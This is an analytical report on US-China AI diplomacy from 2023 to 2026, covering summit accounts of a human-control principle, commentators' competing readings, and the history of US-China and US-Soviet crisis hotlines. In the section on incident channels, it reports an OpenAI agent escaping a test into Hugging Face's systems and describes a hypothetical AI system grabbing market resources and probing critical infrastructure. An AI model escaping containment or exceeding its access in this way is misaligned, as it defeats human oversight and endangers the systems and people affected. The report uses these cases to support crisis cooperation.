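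But Bessent was describing what he expected the talks to cover, and the September passages mention no exchange of testing methods. Such an exchange would also challenge Trump's refusal to share. Officials can compare methods without handing over a model, but a detailed test for a dangerous ability can reveal what its designers think their own systems can do. The usefulness of the talks would depend on how much each government was willing to reveal.

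Meanwhile, defence officials were working on the military memorandum. They held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, represented the United States, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army's office for international cooperation represented China. According to UA.News's summary of a Pentagon statement, they discussed additional channels for managing crises and ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement and promised further discussions in the coming months.

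The negotiators hoped to reach an understanding by mid-November, in time for Shenzhen. Progress was slow, and sources told the South China Morning Post that disagreements within the US administration were to blame. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relays their account in Russian. If they were right, the delay had little to do with Chinese reluctance, the usual American explanation for weak military contacts.

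### Shenzhen: several versions of one conversation

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed.

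In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) reports from Xinhua, Xi made his proposal on human control and also called for closer coordination against safety risks. According to the same account, Trump praised the momentum in the relationship and said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", but the account includes no reply from him on AI.

Trump's several public accounts are hard to reconcile. At the APEC summit, he opposed global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also called for care with the technology's "bad elements". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations and would work on them together,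 provided the rules did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At a White House press conference on 20 November, he said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

Trump may distinguish between rules set by an international body, which he rejects, and rules he himself negotiates with Xi. That would reconcile the statements, but he has not explained what the guardrails are.

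Bessent was more specific. On the day of Trump's press conference, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he presented this as one of the trip's main achievements. The table compares the different versions.

| Speaker and setting | What the two sides agreed or should do | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, in the meeting (Xinhua, via Global Times) | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI |
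| Trump, to Fox News | Work together on "moderate regulations for safety purposes" | Safety, with no detail |
| Trump, at the White House | Implement "joint guardrails" | Not stated |
| Bessent, to CNBC | Involve humans in "any military decisions that SI makes" | All military decisions made by AI |
| Bessent, later in the same interview | Launch no "major military operation" without a human involved | Major operations only |

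Only Bessent's two versions contain a military rule. Udinmwen pointed out in late November that the two governments still had to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the rule. The White House published fact sheets after Busan, Beijing and Washington, but does not appear to have issued one for Shenzhen. Its rapid-response account on X shared the clip of Bessent's remark, which suggests that the White House was content with his version. It did not answer a request for comment on the agreement before Frudd's article was published.

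Asked how the agreement fits with the race for AI supremacy, Bessent replied that competition has no bearing "when it says that both sides agree" on human involvement. The words "it says" suggest that he had a text in mind, but none has appeared, and he may have been speaking loosely on live television.

No Chinese official appears to have confirmed Bessent's account in public, but China has not denied it either. Xi may have accepted the military rule in private and preferred not to announce a limit on his own armed forces. Or Bessent may have made Xi's general remark about human control sound more definite than it was. The published record does not show which explanation is right, and it is unclear how far to trust one side's report of a private conversation.

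The military rule therefore falls short of the fourth rung, because only one side has announced it. The more general principle of human control over AI comes closer. Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and nine days earlier Bessent had said he wanted human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". The two statements plausibly mean the same thing, but Xi was making a proposal and Bessent was describing his hopes for future talks. Neither man repeated the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

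### The position in early December

聯合新聞網 reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed a second session of the dialogue for 27 November and that their trade negotiators were preparing it. The report does not name the officials who confirmed the date. It is unclear whether the session took place. If it did, the two governments met the only AI deadline they had set in Washington, with three days to spare.

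The incident channel has no announced starting date or contact points. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times still described the hotline as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to bring closer to completion, and neither government has since announced that it is open. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent's work with He as an effort to create a dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other of threats. Such a channel could be little more than an extension of the two men's existing contact, and it is uncertain whether it would outlast their time in office. For now it stays on the second rung, since there is no evidence that either government has sent a message through it.

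There is also no report that the two militaries have signed their memorandum, more than two months after China announced that they would do so as soon as possible. The working group's November meeting shows that negotiations are under way, but not that they are close to finished.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News about two weeks beforehand that Xi would attend, according to a report in the Russian newspaper АиФ, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade will compete with AI for the presidents' attention there, because the trade truce they extended by only two months in September is due to expire less than four weeks after the summit.

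## Four readings of the record

Commentators broadly agree on what Washington and Beijing have published about AI since 2023, but they disagree about what it is worth. Some think the summits have produced only talk. Others think a reliable channel of communication between the two governments would make an AI disaster less likely, even if they never agreed on any rules. A smaller group treats the presidents' statements on human control as the start of a framework. Critics in both countries think the talks could do harm, for opposite reasons.

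These views overlap. Someone can believe the summits have produced no rules and still want a hotline, and several people who warn against a bad bargain want the talks to continue. But the views lead to different expectations for 2027, so events could show some of them are wrong.

### The summits have produced only talk

Sceptics argue that a summit can change how a government behaves only if its results meet four conditions, and that the AI results meet none of them. Both sides must accept one text. The text must define its terms, because otherwise each side could claim to have complied whatever it did. Each side must have some means of checking the other. The commitment must also outlast the officials who negotiated it.

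Salát's *Much Ado About Nothing*, an essay on the May 2026 summit for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, notes that the two presidents issued no joint statement, held no joint press conference and signed no agreements. He observes that the accounts governments publish after such meetings often read like records of two different negotiations, and that both sides in Beijing were speaking mainly to their own citizens. Salát was writing about trade, Taiwan and Iran, so he supports the sceptics' view of summits in general more than their view of the AI talks. The AI passages the two governments published in September also matched each other much more closely than the May accounts did. Sceptics can reply that those passages announced only a dialogue and a channel, which are easy to word identically.

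The lack of definitions worries even people who support the principle of human control. Commenting on the Shenzhen announcement in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. Unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Liao agrees with Trump and Xi that humans should be involved, but what Bessent announced doesn't include the limits he considers necessary.

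In *Beyond Taiwan, a 'Decent Peace' at the Trump-Xi Summit*, Michael Froman (2026), president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US trade representative, wrote that the Beijing meeting had met low expectations. He thought the protocol on non-state actors was a worthy effort, but he worried more about China's own use of AI in military and cyber operations, which the protocol did not seem to cover. The Shenzhen announcement partly addresses his concern about military use. It does not mention cyber operations, so it covers them only if the two governments count them as major military operations.

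Sceptics' last objection is that each American team starts again. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months after Geneva and did not invite China. Some people expected Trump to revive the dialogue when he returned to office, but his administration showed little interest in it and focused on chips and computing power for most of the next year. The New York session supports the sceptics' view, since China's commerce ministry called it a first dialogue even though it took place more than two years after Geneva.

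Most reactions to the Washington summit were similar. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though modest steps might lead to closer ties. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was harsher. The summary of his essay warns that people may remember the summit as a "fatal blunder", at which both governments and the AI industry preferred ceremony to action.

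If the sceptics are right, the Miami summit in December and the meetings of 2027 will bring more friendly statements but no text that defines a military decision or a reportable incident. The promised incident channel will either not open or open without a clear purpose. A trade dispute could end the AI talks, because the same officials run the trade talks too. No company or armed force in either country will change its conduct because of what the presidents said.

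A published agreement with definitions and deadlines would refute the sceptics' view, but lesser results would also weaken it. Diana Choyleva, the founder of a consultancy on China's economy, shares the sceptics' low opinion of the Biden-era talks. She writes in Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (2026) that they "produced little beyond dialogue". Yet she would count even a limited mechanism for managing the most dangerous uses of AI as a meaningful sign. It would also count against the sceptics if new negotiators took up the old agenda where their predecessors left it.

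The sceptics' evidence does not cover what the two governments may have agreed in private. Salát himself points out that the most important negotiations take place behind closed doors, and governments sometimes keep the details of a crisis arrangement confidential for good reasons. The absence of a public text is strong evidence that the two governments have accepted no public obligation, but weaker evidence that they have settled nothing.

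### A channel is itself a safety measure

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, makes the fullest Chinese case for starting with contact. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a faulty warning, a misidentified object or an unintended cyber operation could look like a deliberate attack to the other side. Because the two governments distrust each other and might have little time or information to check, one could retaliate for something nobody had ordered. A prompt explanation from the other capital might prevent that, and the two governments can arrange to give one without agreeing on how anyone should build or use AI.

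Lawfare published two scenarios of this kind in an early proposal for an AI hotline. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses touch with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China's military to know that the system's actions are unintended. In the other, Chinese officials learn that an AI system in a third country has begun gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. The two governments may have only minutes to act together.

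Part of this has already happened. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. For Xiao, the incident shows how capable autonomous agents have become and why countries need each other's help when one fails. Hugging Face is based in the United States, so the break-in did not immediately raise the question of a foreign attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese bank's systems instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the US government had sent it.

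The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals, a telephone link between their defence ministries, and contacts through their embassies. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for officials, finds that these channels fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. For example, an officer who answers the defence telephone may lack the expertise to handle a report that criminals have stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and let anyone who has them run it.

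Xiao identifies a related problem inside each country. Companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. She therefore suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, an arrangement that could become more formal as the dialogue matures. These contacts would handle major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), serious AI-enabled cyber events, failures affecting critical infrastructure, and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Her list appeared three weeks before the presidents announced their incident channel, and it is more specific than anything either government has published about the channel.

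People who hold this view also believe that regular contact has to come before rules. Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his version "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present, and that each government will reduce the risks of its own systems when it judges that its own security requires this, whatever the other does. Talks can still help each side get better at reducing those risks and learn what the other is doing. Without such knowledge, he argues, leaders in both capitals will assume the other side has abandoned caution in order to win.

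In Sheehan's view, American officials can learn from their Chinese counterparts without simply believing them when they say their government takes a risk very seriously. Over a long technical conversation, the Americans can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. That gives them some evidence of what Beijing might do, though no guarantee. It also means that the quality of the participants matters more than the wording of the communiqué.

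Experts who explain how to test for a dangerous ability could also reveal how to build it. Sheehan accepts that the two can be hard to separate and proposes a rule of thumb. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have it. Where the balance is less favourable, experts can discuss their general approach and leave out the details.

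Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, is more specific about the limits in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He would let the two sides discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. He would not let them share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to consult the leading AI companies so that officials don't accidentally give away secrets, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

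Singer argues that Geneva's failure does not rule out another attempt, because China has since come to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that their results resembled his company's. Jewish World Review also cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This growth means that Beijing has more specialists to send to talks, though it does not prove that Chinese officials have changed their minds.

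Analysts differ somewhat on how much the talks should attempt. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and autonomous military escalation. Brookings considers this too much for the next phase and wants officials to exchange methods without bargaining over them. Xiao, whose position is between these two, proposes a regular technical working group and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. She also suggests the governments could show goodwill on less sensitive subjects, such as protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) took a similarly gradual view, crediting the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

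On this view, the two governments should name contact points for the incident channel during 2027 and test them before an emergency. Their specialists should meet more than once, and in time each side should be able to describe the other's safety testing more accurately than it can now. If a serious incident crosses a border, officials should use the channel, and the other government should take their message into account.

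The case for a channel would be much weaker if, in a serious incident, nobody called, nobody answered, or the other side dismissed the call as a lie. Xiao herself writes that progress in the official talks probably requires a minimum of mutual confidence, and she recommends that governments avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. If contact depends on good relations, the channel may fail when a misunderstanding is likely.

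The case would also be weaker if early disasters came mainly from deliberate misuse or from companies rushing out unsafe products. Explaining a disaster afterwards would then prevent less of the harm, although the technical exchanges might still help. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

### Human control is the start of a framework

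Other observers give more weight to what the presidents have said about human control. They argue that when a president states a principle in public, his officials learn what policy to follow, and other people can cite the principle when a ministry, a company or an army departs from it. Definitions and procedures, in their view, come later, once officials have to apply the principle to particular cases.

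The first step is easiest to defend for China. Froman dismisses Beijing's diplomatic slogans as "word salad", but he supposes that they carry a meaningful signal through the Chinese system. In July 2026, as Xiao reports, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". According to ABC News, he used almost the same phrase in his opening remarks at the Washington summit, and he returned to it in Shenzhen. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this repetition that the phrase is settled policy. But it also suggests that if Trump obtained only that phrase in Shenzhen, he obtained nothing new.

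It is less clear that officials in Washington treat the words as an instruction. Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" without describing them, and the best-known American version of the military rule comes from a Treasury secretary. Salát writes that the American side at the Beijing summit clearly lacked an experienced China specialist who could interpret Beijing's conceptual language. What the Chinese meant as a political framework may have sounded to Trump's team like the usual pleasantries. If the same happened with "human control", Chinese officials may treat the phrase as an instruction while American officials see little meaning in it.

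The second step is that others can cite the standard, whether or not officials obey it. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces. Congress has not passed either, but their supporters can now quote a Republican administration's claim that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Foreign governments, including China's, can quote it too.

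Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, has the clearest plan for making the existing statements firmer. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a digest of Chinese views from May 2026, summarises his proposal to build on the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons. Sun would bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take the principle to the United Nations. He would also have China and the United States work out detailed methods of assessing and controlling the risks.

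Britain and France made their own promise of human control alongside the United States in 2022, so Russia is the difficult one of the three countries Sun names. Trump's three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, held after the bilateral talks in Shenzhen, at least provides an occasion to raise the issue with Russia. Sun's other task may be harder. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, because armed forces will want it for some purposes. The two governments would have to agree on which uses are acceptable and which cross a red line.

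Sun proposes building on the statements, which is more modest than claiming they already amount to rules. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise treats the dialogue as a place to define urgent safety concerns and explore possible deliverables. Brookings suggests that the Lima sentence could serve as a model for later understandings, but doesn't want the talks to aim for shared norms. Bessent and Trump make the boldest claims about what the presidents have already achieved, and both have an interest in making the summit look productive.

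Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, doubts that the nuclear sentence will lead to limits on other military uses of AI. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit, he called it sensible and important but described nuclear weapons as probably "a class of one". He sees no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Bessent's announcement six months later tests that claim. McGuire was too pessimistic if Beijing confirms that the rule covers all major military operations, but his case will be stronger if no Chinese official ever does.

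If a framework is emerging, as some people think, a Chinese official will probably repeat the military version of the rule in 2027, or the two presidents will put it in writing. The rule should also appear in lower-level documents. On 30 September, according to Frudd, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. If the bureaucracy follows the Shenzhen principle, the new command's instructions should specify which of its decisions require a person. China's armed forces should produce similar instructions, though outsiders may never see them.

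This view would be much weaker if a year passed without a definition, a written instruction or a Chinese confirmation. We would learn more from a public violation. Suppose one country deployed a weapon that could begin a major attack without human approval. If the other country protested and cited the presidents' agreement, the principle would have some force even though the first country had ignored it. If nobody mentioned the agreement, it would be hard to argue that it had become a standard.

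### The talks could do harm

#### American fears

McGuire is also the most prominent American among those who fear a bad bargain. He argues that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and cares more about closing that gap than about what criminals or terrorists might do with a dangerous model, so it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. In a deal, Washington would give up something valuable, such as its controls on advanced chips, for a promise to limit AI that it could not verify and that he thinks China would be unlikely to keep.

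He would keep the dialogue but limit it to safety, while Washington puts "maximum pressure" on China by closing the loopholes in its export controls. He estimates that this could lengthen the American lead to 18 to 24 months, since Chinese companies will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026. Beijing would then have more reason to accept limits on both sides, and more reason to comply, because it would fear that superior American systems would catch it cheating. The argument depends on Beijing responding to a widening gap by negotiating, but it might instead work harder on its own chips, as Chinese commentators say it will.

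Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes another argument for keeping the lead, made by Anthropic. If Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products quickly and spend less time making them safe. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from tighter controls, which is a reason for caution about the argument but doesn't make it wrong. Bessent made a related point in May, saying he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

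The bargain that worries these critics has serious advocates. Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the export controls "an act of aggression." He thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact because, he says, they did not stop China from building powerful AI.

But opposition to trading chips for safety extends well beyond the hawks. Singer, who wanted the dialogue to begin, rejects any such deal. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips, because a government that adopts safety measures as a grudging concession will not carry them out properly. Triolo, by contrast, argues that a strategy of publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder.

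There is little sign so far of the trade that McGuire fears. Shortly after the Beijing talks, Froman noted reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. But the Trump administration had approved limited H200 exports in January, four months before the presidents agreed to a dialogue. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the chips and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence. The Commerce Department then tightened its rules just before Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a threat to the détente.

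Officials might also make a less visible concession by delaying a new restriction to avoid spoiling a summit, and nobody outside the government would know. Xiao recommends roughly this kind of restraint before each dialogue to make technical cooperation possible. McGuire would probably see it as giving Beijing time to catch up in return for attending a meeting.

#### Chinese fears

Chinese critics start from the American conduct that McGuire wants to intensify. They say Washington treats AI as a contest and restricts China's access to chips. The United States also has the most advanced systems, so a limit on new capabilities would preserve its lead. American companies and agencies have written many of the tests of model safety. The critics argue that a safety agreement based on such limits and tests could make China's disadvantage permanent, even if its proposers did not intend that.

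This suspicion predates Trump's second term. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accused the United States of weaponising AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), published the day after the Geneva meeting. In the same article, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that recent American moves showed hardliners would not change. Both were speaking to a state-run newspaper, but Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap suggests that those officials say similar things in private.

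Cold War history sharpens the fear. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists also believe Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the country's decline. Many Americans remember those agreements as a success for both sides, but offering them as a model may confirm a Chinese official's worst suspicion.

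Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out the conditions on which a Chinese critic might accept cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that she supports exchanges on incident reporting, model testing and deepfake detection, provided they are reciprocal. In her view, China would not join systems of risk assessment or technology review that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers, and she does not want a few technological powers to govern AI without developing countries.

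The Mythos episode shows how the fear of a trap can both discourage and encourage talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first regarded the claims about the model as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. Later Beijing began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecommunications and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules against misuse, though it also hopes that AI agents will help it overtake the United States.

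Bessent's comments after Shenzhen gave the critics new material. When he announced the agreement on military decisions in an interview, he also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese state media explain Washington's interest in talks differently. According to Asia Times (2026), they said in the summer that the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. Washington did tighten them, but that does not establish that fear was its motive for talking.

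American and Chinese critics therefore predict different harms. Americans who share McGuire's view expect Chinese officials to bring up chips whenever the talks turn to safety, and to offer vague promises in return for relief from chip restrictions. Chinese critics expect Washington to keep adding restrictions during the talks, and to use safety tests or security reviews to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets.

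The American fear would look weaker if the two sides met regularly for a year, the United States kept its controls, and Chinese specialists still contributed useful information. The Chinese fear would look weaker if Washington accepted a limit on its own systems or adopted a testing method that Chinese researchers had developed. Sheehan thinks such a method could well appear, because future breakthroughs in safety may come from China. The limit is the less likely of the two, because Trump refused in September to put "brakes" on American AI.

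### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead. But the four views also depend on claims about how governments behave, and evidence can support or undermine those claims.

1. Do governments use a channel in a crisis, and does the side that receives a message believe it? The case for starting with contact depends on the answer.
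2. What would the pledges of human control require a commander, an engineer or a president to do? If they would allow every weapon that either country plans to build, they are a poor foundation for a framework.
3. Do governments keep promises that nobody can inspect? McGuire assumes that China would not, while supporters of a shared principle need at least some compliance without verification.
4. Can two countries agree on rules for a technology while each is trying to beat the other at it? Critics on both sides suspect that one rival would use the rules to gain an advantage, whereas people who see a framework emerging believe that a common danger can be enough.

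## Whether a channel works when a crisis comes

The case for an incident channel assumes that in an emergency one government will message the other and get an answer soon enough to affect what both do. The United States and China have had military channels since 1998, but these have mostly worked poorly in crises. Chinese officials did not answer for hours after a mid-air collision in 2001, cancelled military talks in August 2022, and refused a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023. Washington and Moscow did better during the Cold War, with a hotline and an agreement on incidents at sea.

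### The US-China record

The first standing military channel consisted only of meetings. William Cohen, the US defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* in Beijing on 19 January 1998. It provides for annual meetings, working groups of specialists, and special meetings on particular concerns. Both sides must approve each agenda, and a special meeting takes place only if both want one. The agreement sets no rules on how close a ship or aircraft may come, creates no emergency line, and does not require either side to answer a question. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command has described the talks as "not designed to resolve areas of disagreement". The annual meetings also fell behind schedule, and the one in April 2002 was only the third, according to the Office of International Information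 Programs (2002), a US government press service.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided in international airspace about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base, and China held its 24 American crew members for 11 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), American officials had already protested that Chinese pilots were flying dangerously close. Both governments knew about the danger and had a forum for discussing it, but the interceptions continued.

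Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, telephoned the Chinese foreign ministry that morning, but "they weren't answering the phone", he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026). The ministry called him at about 9pm, roughly 12 hours after the collision. Prueher thinks Chinese officials wanted to settle their own position before they spoke to anyone. An American official first saw the crew around midnight on 3 April. Two days later, The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* reports, senior officials in Washington were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts. The Pentagon then suggested that the 1998 agreement might be a basis for discussing the collision. The two militaries held a special meeting under that agreement in September, five months after the crew had gone home.

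The greatest danger may have passed within minutes, before any call between capitals could have helped. Shane Osborn, who was flying the EP-3, told The Wire China that the pilot of a second Chinese fighter moved in behind his crippled plane and asked for permission to shoot it down. By Osborn's account, controllers at the fighter's base refused.

Diplomacy did resolve the rest, and the two governments had plenty of ways to talk once both were ready to. The apparent turning point, according to the Congressional Research Service, was a letter from Secretary of State Colin Powell to Vice-Premier Qian Qichen on 4 April. When Prueher suspected that the foreign ministry was not passing on his views accurately, he turned to two people close to President Jiang Zemin whom he had taken care to meet over tea beforehand. The Americans finally signed a letter saying they were sorry for the pilot's death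 and for the unauthorised landing.

In November 2007 China agreed to a defence hotline that Washington had wanted for years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. The two defence ministries signed the arrangement in February 2008. China suspended military exchanges that October and again in January 2010, both times over American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Joe Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said a hotline to Beijing had rung in an empty room for hours when Americans tried to use it.

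After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. UA.News reports that it also suspended the hotline, although the foreign ministry did not mention one in its published list of measures. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

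Biden and Xi restored the military contacts at Woodside that November, but officials made little use of the hotline afterwards, according to UA.News. The working group that met in Washington in November 2026 to discuss crisis communication was also a revival. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) counts that meeting as the group's fourth, whereas UA.News had called it the first. The Pentagon announced a meeting of a similarly named group in 2020, which supports Global Times' count.

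Communication has worked better in other crises. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2019) finds that regular communication, Chinese openness and American restraint reduced anxiety and the risk of misjudgment in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. He called again in January 2021, and later told the Senate that he had meant to reassure China. Most of what is known about these calls comes from Milley, but Li did take them, and Beijing wanted reassurance.

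Austin's call in 2023 came just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing could protest by refusing the call and lose little, since the Americans usually wanted military contact more than the Chinese did. The Congressional Research Service describes a debate over whether American eagerness for these exchanges gives China's armed forces leverage. It also describes the view that competing interests are the main problem and misunderstanding is secondary. The 2001 collision supports that view. Jiang demanded an end to American reconnaissance flights along China's coast, so an agreement to make the flights safer would have helped the Americans continue what he wanted to stop.

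### What Washington and Moscow did differently

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to arrive. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. The link used teleprinters, and each side wrote in its own language. Their memorandum required each government to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to catch faults quickly.

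Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and the US Navy sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Soviet forces watching the fleet could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

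An AI incident channel would ideally carry explanations like Johnson's, but the hotline also carried threats. On 10 June Kosygin warned that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Israel agreed to a ceasefire that day, after taking the ground it wanted. The hotline helped each leader understand the other, but it is hard to say how much it helped end the war. The hotline also did not guarantee honest answers. When Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops.

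The agreement on incidents at sea dealt with everyday encounters between American and Soviet warships, which for years had shadowed each other at close range, practised attacks on each other and sometimes collided. The Federation of American Scientists records that Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of talks, the US navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement during the Moscow summit of May 1972.

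The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement combined a communication channel with rules of conduct. A ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Each navy reported incidents through naval attachés, and the two met every year to review them. The rules let officers discuss whether a crew had aimed a gun without first settling whether its ship should have been there. Serious incidents became less common, and the annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

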